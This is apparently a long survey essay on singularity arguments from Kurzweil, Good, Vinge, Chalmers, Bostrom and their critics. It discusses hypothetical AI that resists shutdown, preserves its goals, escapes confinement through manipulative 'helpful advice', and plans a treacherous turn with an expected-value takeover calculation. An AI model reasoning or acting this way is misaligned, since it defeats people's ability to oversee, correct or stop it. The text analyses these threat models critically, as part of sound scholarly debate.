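Kurzweil expects progress to escape the control of people as they are now. In 2001 he asked what a thousand scientists could achieve if each were a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thought a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium for them. They would use it to make themselves more intelligent still, and once they thought a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. At that point, Kurzweil wrote, progress will "literally get out of our control", and people will lose the illusion that they can pull the plug.

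In the same essay, he wrote that superhuman intelligences will seem to biological humans to be their "transcendent servants". The two statements are compatible if the servants choose to serve. Kurzweil thinks they will, because they will revere their biological origins and satisfying human wishes will take only a trivial part of their power. Needing so little power would make it easy for them to help, but it would not give them a motive. He does not explain where the reverence would come from, although people who refuse to merge would depend on it entirely.

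In the TIME essay, Kurzweil raises a different problem for those who do merge. He starts from a 2023 declaration in which the United States urged countries to keep nuclear weapons under human control. If people authorise an AI to stop an incoming nuclear attack, they must decide how much freedom to give it, and an AI general enough to stop an attack could also carry one out. Kurzweil then asks what human control will mean, and where human decision-making will be, in the late 2030s, when human thinking is largely nonbiological.

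Instead of answering, Kurzweil advises people to stop relying on the "unstable distinction between humans and AI" and to concentrate on making AI systems safe. This advice is reasonable, but it undercuts his claim that AI will be safe because it will be us. If the distinction is too unstable to define human control, then counting AI as human cannot show that it is safe.

Kurzweil also grants that people will not fully understand most of a superintelligence's decisions, even if it explains them. He compares it to a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The best player in the world could listen to its reasons and still not fully grasp them. One line of research he finds promising, eliciting latent knowledge, aims to make an AI report all the relevant information it has, not just what the questioner would like to hear.

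Kurzweil allows that a player with an enhanced brain might be able to follow the explanation. But he expects human-level AI by 2029 and full brain–computer connections only in the 2030s, so the enhancement would come too late to help at first. In the book, he expects engineers to build these interfaces with the aid of superhuman AI, which means people would have to trust a superhuman machine before they could merge with it.

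The connection would also give other people access to the brain. Kurzweil warned in 2001 that hackers could take over the nanobots in a person's head. A government, an extremist group or a clever individual could put undetectable nanobots into food or water and use them to spy on people's thoughts or even control them.

Finally, it is uncertain whether the people who merged would still exist afterwards. In a 2001 thought experiment, Kurzweil imagined doctors replacing his neurons with electronic ones, a few at a time. After each operation he feels like the same man, and his friends agree. But the result is the same as if the doctors had scanned his brain, built a copy and destroyed the original, and he had already concluded that such a copy would not be him. He left the puzzle open because the body also constantly replaces its own particles. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune quotes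 alongside him, takes the darker view that people who radically enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it.

### The dispute with Bill Joy

The best-known reply to Kurzweil's optimism is "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 article in *Wired* by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared technologies that can copy themselves, such as engineered pathogens and nanobots. Unlike a conventional weapon, which does its damage once, they can spread from a single release, as plagues did in earlier centuries. Joy called on scientists to give up some of these technologies, a proposal he called relinquishment.

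Organisers of public events often paired Joy as the pessimist with Kurzweil as the optimist, but Kurzweil usually ended up defending Joy's claim that the dangers were feasible. At one event, a Nobel laureate dismissed the dangers, arguing that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years at the rate of progress in 2000. But if his law is right, that much progress would take only 25 calendar years, and the dangers would arrive as early as the benefits he expected.

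They differed over how much technology to relinquish. Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted to give up all of it, which Kurzweil rejected as neither desirable nor feasible. Kurzweil also argued against giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology, because the field results from a general trend toward smaller devices and many separate projects with different goals contribute to it. He said a ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise. More people would also die, since the same research might cure cancer. He quoted with approval Kaczynski's argument that a society cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because modern medicine needs chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich economy.

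Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine grained" relinquishment, which rules out specific dangerous designs. The Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, had proposed that researchers should not build machines able to replicate in a natural environment. Another proposal was to ban replicating machines that carry their own instructions. In Ralph Merkle's broadcast architecture, each machine must get its instructions from a secure central server, which can withhold them. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, police surveillance and technological "immune systems."

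The broadcast architecture might well work for nanobots that follow the rules, but it is much less suited to AI. When Kurzweil described the danger of human-level AI in 2006, he had in mind a machine that has a copy of its own design and can improve it, so it already has the instructions that the server is supposed to withhold.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks, but antivirus measures have kept the damage far below the benefits of computing. To the objection that computer viruses do not kill, Kurzweil replied that this makes people more willing to write them and society less determined to fight them, so the response to a lethal replicator would be much stronger. Society may indeed try harder, but programmers learned to stop viruses only after many had got through, and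 a sufficiently lethal replicator might leave no one alive to improve the defences.

### How his account of the dangers changed

In 2001 the dangers Kurzweil discussed at length were pathogens and nanobots. He knew that the prospect of superhuman machines alarmed many people, but he answered them with the passage about transcendent servants, and he called the Singularity itself "not a grave danger to be avoided". The 2005 book seems to have kept this emphasis. *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* describes the book's section on dangers as covering genetic engineering and nanobots but, puzzlingly, not AI, which comes up only briefly some twenty pages later.

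A year later, in the 2006 article, Kurzweil reversed this ranking and called unfriendly AI "the most daunting challenge", more serious than biotechnology or nanotechnology. He defined it as AI that lacks human values, such as preserving human civilisation, and noted that it might improve its own design very rapidly. In a 2017 interview with Fortune, he described all three technologies as "potentially existential risks", but also said that human life has clearly got better overall.

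By 2024 Kurzweil had put the warning in the introduction to his book, where he lists AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as possible causes of existential catastrophe and writes that if people fail to meet the challenges ahead, "our very survival is in question". The TIME essay is more political than his earlier texts. In it he welcomes the principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, one of which opposes an arms race in autonomous weapons and another the use of superintelligence for the benefit of a single state. He also welcomes the European Union's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries promised in 2023 to prioritize safe AI development.

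Some of Kurzweil's views have hardly changed. He still thinks it very difficult to restrict any fundamental AI capability, much as he thought it futile to ban nanotechnology. He considers better human government and institutions the most important safeguard, and he is encouraged by the Cold War, because most people around him in his youth thought nuclear war almost inevitable and it did not happen. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since nuclear weapons do not act on their own, while the threat central to his 2006 account could outthink the people trying to restrain it.

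Kurzweil also still expects human-level AI to arrive in 2029. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him standing by that date on the *Moonshots* podcast. Elon Musk had said 2026, and Kurzweil answered that many things that year would remind people of human-level AI, but nothing would really convince them.

In November 2026, when Kurzweil was an adviser to the brain–computer interface company Subsense, he described merging with AI to Fortune as the latest example of what people have always done. "We expand how we think," he said. "That's the definition of humans." By that definition, no enhancement could make a person less human.

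## Good and Vinge: the singularity as the arrival of superhuman minds

Kurzweil sees the Singularity as the latest stage of an acceleration that began with the first cells. I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge instead expected a break with the past and attributed it to a single cause, the first mind more intelligent than any human. If they are right, past trends may help to date the arrival of that mind, but they are a poor guide to what follows, because humans would no longer be the ones producing the trends.

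### Good's argument of 1965

Good worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the two men already talked about intelligent machines there. Two decades later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument for an intelligence explosion takes up three sentences, which Vinge quotes in full. Its steps are:

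1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

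Step 3 is almost true by definition. If people built the machine and it designs better than they do, it can design something better than itself, as long as something better is possible. Step 4 also requires each new machine to improve on the last by a similar amount, or the explosion dies down after a few rounds. Good gave no argument that this would happen, writing only that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

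Barrat notes that people who quote the passage usually leave out the condition in step 5. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2010), and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by Yudkowsky (2013), both end the quotation just before it. The condition changes the conclusion substantially. Good expected the machine to tell people how to control it, rather than expecting them to work this out themselves. But a machine that gives honest advice about its own control is already under control in the way that matters, so people would get the advice only if they had already solved most of the problem without it.

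In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had earlier sketched how to build the first such machine. Engineers would begin with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably reach that of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to advance far faster after that than it ever had. The small added expense of going from an ordinary baby to Newton implies that human ability is not a natural stopping place.

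He also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, so he proposed letting it improve itself, for example by growing larger. That deals with the refusal, but a machine selfish enough to refuse is also unlikely to be the docile adviser he described in 1965. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling, but if it had one, he looked to specially bred human geniuses.

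In 1962 Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. Both dates passed without one, which counts against his judgement of how hard the first machine would be to build, but not against his argument about what would happen afterwards. Good may have come to doubt that argument too. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and close friend for thirty years, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

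### Vinge's runaway and the limits of prediction

Vinge widened the argument from machines to any mind more intelligent than a human, including enhanced people and networks together with their users. All four of his routes to such a mind, except the biological one, depend largely on better hardware, so he based his dates on the hardware trend. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own range, 2005 to 2030, is almost the same and has not yet ended. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for thirty years.

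Vinge's account of the runaway starts from evolution. Animals can adapt and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works, because they can test a change only by trying it and surviving or dying. Humans can imagine what would happen and discard bad ideas, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at far higher speed would be as different from people as people are from other animals. It would also create still more intelligent minds, in less time than its own creation took. Vinge calls this an exponential runaway, although steps that keep getting shorter make growth faster than exponential. He thought developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within the next century. The event that sets off the runaway might surprise even the researchers responsible.

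He also described how the world would look if he was wrong. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave the machines of 1992 ten billion times too weak. In that case, Vinge wrote, engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex design of chips, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would own very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". By Kurzweil's figures, price-performance has kept doubling, so the predicted leveling off did not happen. That removes one reason for doubt, but fast hardware does not prove that anyone can write the software for a superhuman mind.

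Vinge's event horizon thesis follows from his proposed cause, the arrival of superhuman minds. People forecast human affairs by asking what they would do in someone else's place, and this fails when the other person or machine is much cleverer. In his 2007 essay on the three schools, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky illustrates the strict form of the thesis with chess, saying that to know where the program Deep Blue will move, you would have to play at its level.

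But someone who cannot predict the program's next move can still confidently predict that it will beat him. If you know a player's goal and skill, you know something about how the game will end. Vinge did not hold the strict form of his thesis consistently either. He thought people could make their best guesses about the later world by thinking about what superhuman minds would be like, and he made several such guesses. His thesis is more plausible as a claim about detail. It gives much more reason to doubt a timetable of inventions for the 2040s than to doubt a judgement about who will hold power.

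### Why Vinge thought confinement would fail

Vinge distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind, though he admitted that it is hard to say what that would be like. To illustrate the difference, he asked the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might not produce a single human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. He thought most speculation about superintelligence pictured only the weak kind.

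Vinge argued that even the weak kind of superhuman mind would escape. Eric Drexler had proposed that people could physically confine such machines, or build rules into them, and then examine and safely use their results. In Vinge's thought experiment, you are locked in your house with a narrow data link to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do, so ten years of your thought take about five minutes of their time. Vinge argued that over some years of your own time, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free.

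The example assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the masters act on what it tells them. They could check everything before acting on it, but they would check a million times more slowly than the machine produced its advice, and so would lose most of the benefit of building it. Vinge's objection to built-in rules is similar. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous models. In both cases, the safeguard would fail mainly because the owners want to get full use out of the machine.

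For the same reason, Vinge thought that if the singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Even if all governments understood the danger and were in deadly fear of it, he wrote, a law against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. Chalmers heard a similar argument from cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent human-level AI because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. This is good evidence of how rivals reason when they cannot trust each other, but weaker evidence that they can never reach an agreement. Vinge does not discuss what would happen if each rival could check what the others were building.

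If nobody could prevent or contain the singularity, the remaining question was how superhuman minds would behave, which Vinge thought Good had not faced. Vinge wrote that a machine of the sort Good described would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He considered human extinction possible, and perhaps not the most frightening outcome, because such minds might use humans as people use animals. For comfort he turned to a rule he remembered hearing from Good in the 1960s, though he could never find the source, that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He loved the idea but admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it and that it is very hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

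### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge also put some hope in making people smarter with computers, networks and interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought this was probably much easier than AI, because a human brain already contains the solutions to the hardest problems. He guessed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

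Most of Vinge's proposals were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and he wanted software that would make a group think better than its members. He thought the internet and its users might reach the singularity first. He thought direct links to the brain would be harder. A link of a hundred bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, but one of a million bits per second through the optic nerves would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and a web of very precisely placed electrodes.

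Vinge had hoped to find a clearly safer way to reach the singularity, but conceded that he had not. One of his readers pointed out that amplifying the intelligence of individuals creates a "rather sinister elite". Human minds were also shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, so Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might turn out much kinder than an enhanced person. Kurzweil, by contrast, counted on machines patterned after the brain to inherit human morals.

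Vinge's best-case future closely resembles Kurzweil's. People become their own successors, and those who stay unaltered are treated kindly and may even seem to command godlike slaves. Vinge was less sure than Kurzweil that anyone would survive the change in a meaningful sense. He wrote that a mind that stayed the same size would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, so an immortal mind has to grow. Once it has grown enough, it may feel little kinship with the person it used to be.

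Chalmers doubts that amplifying human intelligence can remain the main route to superhuman minds for long. Biological tissue limits the speed of any mind that depends on it, and the brain's layout may limit thinking too. He therefore expects enhanced brains to be at best a first stage, after which people either give up the biological core or design entirely new systems.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that a critic can see exactly what has to be false if the conclusion is false. He uses AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

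1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every step also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

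Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He concedes that the second argument is weaker if evolution needed enormous luck. He was much more cautious about dates than Kurzweil. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He considered software the main bottleneck, so he thought hardware trends were a poor guide.

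Chalmers's second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve to get a more intelligent system. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers remarks, having better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Copying a brain has the same defect, because past a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. A learning program is extendible because its makers can improve the learning method or train the program for longer, and Chalmers expects AI+ to follow. This favours the route to human-level AI that Kurzweil described in 2024 over his earlier plan to copy the brain.

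The third premise is Good's step 4, and Chalmers supplies the missing assumption. His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine can build a successor δ times as intelligent as itself. After n generations, intelligence is

G_n = δ^n · G_0

where G_0 is the level at the start. With δ = 1.1, a gain of 10 percent each time, the hundredth part of the journey looks unimpressive, but intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th generation. If instead the gains halve, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the process never stops and yet never gets anywhere. The total gain levels off at about 21 percent. Both series consist of machines that build better machines, as Good required, and only the first is an explosion.

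Chalmers calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument. He defends it by pointing out that fairly small differences between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. The example is suggestive, but it compares people at one moment. Machines that improve one another would be working on a problem that may get harder with each improvement, and the example gives no information about that. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes the work of the philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the argument from proportionality.

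The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose three machines score 10, 100 and 1,000, so that each step is a tenfold increase. On a logarithmic scale, they score 1, 2 and 3, so the first step is a doubling and the second is an increase of only one half. The thesis therefore holds on the first scale but not on the second. Chalmers replies that the measure has to agree with intuitive judgements of intelligence. That is reasonable for comparing people, but nobody has intuitions about a mind that exceeds ours as much as ours exceeds a mouse's.

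Chalmers therefore offers a version that does not require a measure of general intelligence. It requires some ability, such as programming, that grows through its own use, so that better programmers can create proportionately better programmers. It also requires a link between that ability and something people care about, such as science. If the link is weak, programming ability could grow explosively while most other abilities barely improve. He suspects that enough abilities are linked to make the result interesting, but he calls this an open question.

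Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. People might no longer want to build more intelligent machines, or machines that surpass human intelligence might decide, like Good's selfish machine, that creating their successors is not in their interest. Vinge argues from competition that a single group or machine that wants to continue would be enough. Chalmers replies that other systems at the same level might already be able to stop it.

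### How the three schools conflict

Kurzweil's argument and those of Good and Vinge look like parts of one case, and people often present them that way. In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky divided each argument into a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change will be faster than people expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date inventions in advance |
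| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than human will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, up to physical limits |

The core claims support one another. If technology speeds up, machines smarter than people will arrive sooner. If those machines can improve themselves, technology will speed up further, and the resulting world will be very strange. The strong versions of these claims, however, conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. The forecast assumes that people can foresee what superhuman designers will do, which contradicts Vinge, and that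 those designers will work at the pace of human engineers, which contradicts Good. The strong form of Vinge's thesis also contradicts Good's intelligence explosion, since "they will quickly become far more intelligent" is a prediction about superhuman minds.

Acceleration can also occur without superhuman minds. Yudkowsky cites the economist Robin Hanson, who modelled an economy in which software copies of human brains do the work. That economy doubles in a matter of months, although none of the copies is smarter than a person.

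Yudkowsky's 2013 paper uses a physical example to show how a smooth curve can mislead. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made critical fission reaction. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled only every two minutes because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Had the immediate neutrons alone multiplied by 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. The number of neutrons each neutron produces differs by well under one percent between the two cases. Fermi stayed safe because he understood uranium; he could not have seen the danger from a graph of the neutron count up to that day. Nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood neutrons, so smooth progress in the past is weak evidence that progress will stay smooth, though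 Yudkowsky does not claim that minds behave like uranium.

The disagreement affects what each school is prepared to forecast. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight and that Moore's law would not solve.

### The sixteen years between 2029 and 2045

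Kurzweil's forecast shows the conflict because it puts sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity. Nearly everything he predicts for those years lies beyond the event horizon under Vinge's definition of the singularity. Good's argument implies that sixteen years is a very long time for machines that can design their own successors.

How long the AIs take depends on what limits them. Kurzweil's 2024 book gives a doubling time of sixteen months for computing price-performance, so sixteen years bring twelve doublings, or a factor of about 4,000. Chalmers quotes an argument that Yudkowsky published in 1996, in which AIs design the computers they run on. Each doubling of speed then halves the time the next one takes, as in hyperbolic growth. If the first takes sixteen months, all twelve take less than 32 months. Yudkowsky has since marked that article obsolete, and the calculation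 leaves out a great deal. Chip factories and experiments do not run faster because the designers think faster, and Chalmers notes that physics must stop the process somewhere. The calculation gives an extreme case, and the true time could lie anywhere between that and Kurzweil's sixteen years.

One of Kurzweil's three reasons for the gap is the billionfold threshold he sets for the Singularity, which he expects machines to reach only in 2045. This explains why he doesn't use the term for anything earlier, but not why the curve should keep its shape after machines take over the design work.

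Another reason for the gap is that Kurzweil's Singularity is a merger of people and machines, and people need time to connect. But that doesn't limit how fast machines with no human attached can improve. If those machines improve quickly, then during the gap they will get ahead of the people who were supposed to merge with them.

Kurzweil's best reason comes from the law of accelerating returns. He can argue that his curve already includes machines that help to build machines, and that human-level AI continues this old process. Yudkowsky replies that all past progress, from farming to computers, came from brains that people could not enlarge, speed up or redesign. An AI could use its gains to improve itself as well as its tools, and Kurzweil's curve contains no data from such a case.

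In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil himself offered a thought experiment about scientists who make a century of progress in an hour, nearly 900,000 times the pace of the year 2000. If the pace doubled every decade, as he assumed in the same essay, it would not reach that level until the 2190s.

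## The argument that superintelligence would oppose human interests

I. J. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would help humanity only if it was docile. Kurzweil expects machines to hold human values because humans make them. The misalignment argument gives reasons to doubt that machines will be docile or hold human values by default. Its standard form comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) and rests on two theses, one about what goals a superintelligence might have and one about what it would do to achieve them. Neither thesis depends on when superintelligence arrives or on a law of technological progress.

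### Almost any goal can go with almost any intelligence

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles and a point's position on one does not limit its position on the other. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any end. A superintelligence could therefore care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values, because its goal is much simpler.

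He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) offers further counterexamples. These count only against a strong form of the thesis, in which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment. The weak form requires only that each pairing is possible in some environment.

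One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and would then want to do it. The 18th-century philosopher David Hume denied this because he thought that no belief moves anyone to act without a desire. Hume's view supports Bostrom's argument, but the argument does not depend on it. Even if moral knowledge motivates everyone who fully grasps it, a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty for grasping it, or it might have a stronger desire for something else. Bostrom borrows an imaginary case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man never cares about pain on future Tuesdays and so prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

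Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the book, his replies to critics of orthogonality rely on the possibility of stable final goals that override everything else. A machine whose goals changed as it learned might come to have better ones, but an agent has a reason to prevent such changes, because a future self with different goals would no longer pursue its current ones.

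*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the story of a machine that turns the whole Earth into paperclips is highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are completely separate. Classical decision theory makes the same assumption by describing what an agent knows and what it wants with independent variables.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the paperclip story as a forecast. The orthogonality thesis claims less, since it concerns which minds are possible, not which are common. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version made up of three claims: superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe; if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with any such goal; and the same is true of any superintelligence they build, directly or indirectly.

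A thesis about possible minds can remove one reason for confidence, the hope that intelligence automatically brings good values, but it cannot show that a misaligned superintelligence is likely. The degree of danger depends on how AI systems actually acquire their goals.

### From possible to likely

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that current methods would almost certainly give a superintelligence the wrong goals. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside a modern AI system until it behaves well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it produced people who like sweetness and now make calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares think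 that a superintelligence would also end up wanting strange things, and that keeping people alive would rarely be the best way to get them. They call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

Critics of this argument can accept that training is imprecise and still doubt that it leads to disaster. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a machine that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous, it would have to give far too little weight to humans losing all power, or so much weight to another goal that nothing could outweigh it. The standard examples of goals going wrong come from very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when its trainers wanted it to open chests.

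The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad put this idea to a language model, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that systems trained on a vast range of human writing are much less likely to misread an instruction so badly.

That answers the fear that a superintelligence would be too literal-minded to understand people. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want, because a system can understand human values without sharing them. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would not benefit from saying so.

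### Why most goals call for similar means

The second thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal, so that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom, who credits earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, lists five:

- **Survival.** An agent that still exists can go on working toward its goal.
- **Keeping its goals.** If someone changes what the agent wants, its present goal loses its best supporter.
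- **Greater intelligence.** Better reasoning leads to better plans.
- **Better technology.** It yields more of whatever the agent wants from the same materials.
- **Resources.** Matter and energy are useful for almost everything.

A superintelligence could come into conflict with people without hating them, even if its goal were harmless. One example is a superintelligence that wants only to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. At first it cooperates, because its owners supply the electricity and would switch it off if it misbehaved. Suppose it expects to calculate 10^15 digits if it cooperates for as long as it runs, but could calculate 10^25 with the matter and energy of the whole planet. People need that matter and energy to live, and they could also switch the machine off. It therefore has two reasons to remove them, and its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

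Let p be the chance that an attempt to take over succeeds, and assume that failure leaves the machine with no digits at all. The attempt then brings p × 10^25 digits on average, and cooperation brings 10^15. The attempt is better whenever

p > 10^15 / 10^25 = 10^−10

or one chance in ten billion. The figures are invented, but any goal without an upper limit gives a similar result if the prize is large enough. The machine would do better still to wait until its chances were good, and its behaviour until then would be exemplary. Bostrom therefore warns against relying on good conduct that is only a means to something else. In the 2014 book he calls the sudden change a "treacherous turn".

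The result is very different for a modest goal. Suppose the machine's goal is just a trillion digits, and it is 99.9 percent sure of finishing them if it cooperates. A takeover then makes sense only if the machine is more than 99.9 percent sure it would succeed. Bostrom argues that even modest goals can call for unlimited resources, since a machine told to make 32 paperclips could keep checking forever that it had made 32. But he adds that this holds only where the extra resources have no relevant downside for the agent. The risk of being switched off is a downside, so a modest goal makes a machine safer for as long as people can stop it.

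### Would an AI seek power over everyone?

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore seize it. He separates three claims that the instrumental convergence thesis tends to combine: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will seek some power, and that many agents will seek so much that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Only the third leads to catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The pi machine harms people because it has no such values. Instrumental convergence therefore can't establish the danger without a separate argument about what goals and values AI systems will have.

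Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. Thorstad examines the theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define the power that an agent has in a situation s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward the agent gets for being in situation s. V*(s) is the total reward it can collect from s onward if it always makes the best choice, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each step's reward counts relative to the step before. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have. Power here means an agent's ability to get whatever it wants. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most goals, a situation with more options gives at least as much power as one with fewer. Being switched off leaves an agent with no options, so most goals give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

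A simplified case shows what "most" means here. Suppose an agent can let itself be switched off or can go to one of four other places and stay there. If you shuffle the rewards among these five outcomes in every possible way, each outcome has the highest reward equally often, so the agent prefers to stay switched on in four shuffles out of five.

Thorstad replies with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland, which replaces the off state with a large group of connected states. In each one the agent harmlessly counts sheep, and it can never leave the group. With 100 such states and the same four alternatives, the agent's favourite state is in Dreamland in 100 cases out of 104, or 96 percent. If this way of counting is sound, engineers could make most agents harmless by adding Dreamland. If it is unsound, because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then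 it is unsound in the original case too.

He also objects that nobody creates an agent by shuffling its rewards. A man who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her has those preferences because of his upbringing, not just luck, even though most ways of shuffling them would make him a criminal. This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. But it works for AI only if training gives machines decent values about as reliably as upbringing gives them to people, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly argues that recent philosophical criticism of the thesis changes what researchers need to show by experiment but does not remove the safety concern.

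In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He defines an agent as having more power when it can choose from a wider range of outcomes and of gambles between outcomes. For several precise versions of this definition, he proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer the position with more power. But he proves that no such measure can rank every pair of positions.

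His proof uses an example with ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other nine equally will choose A because it guarantees a good result, while B gives an 11 in 12 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose B, which gives it a 25 percent chance instead of 11 percent. Someone who does not know the agent's goals cannot tell which position it will choose.

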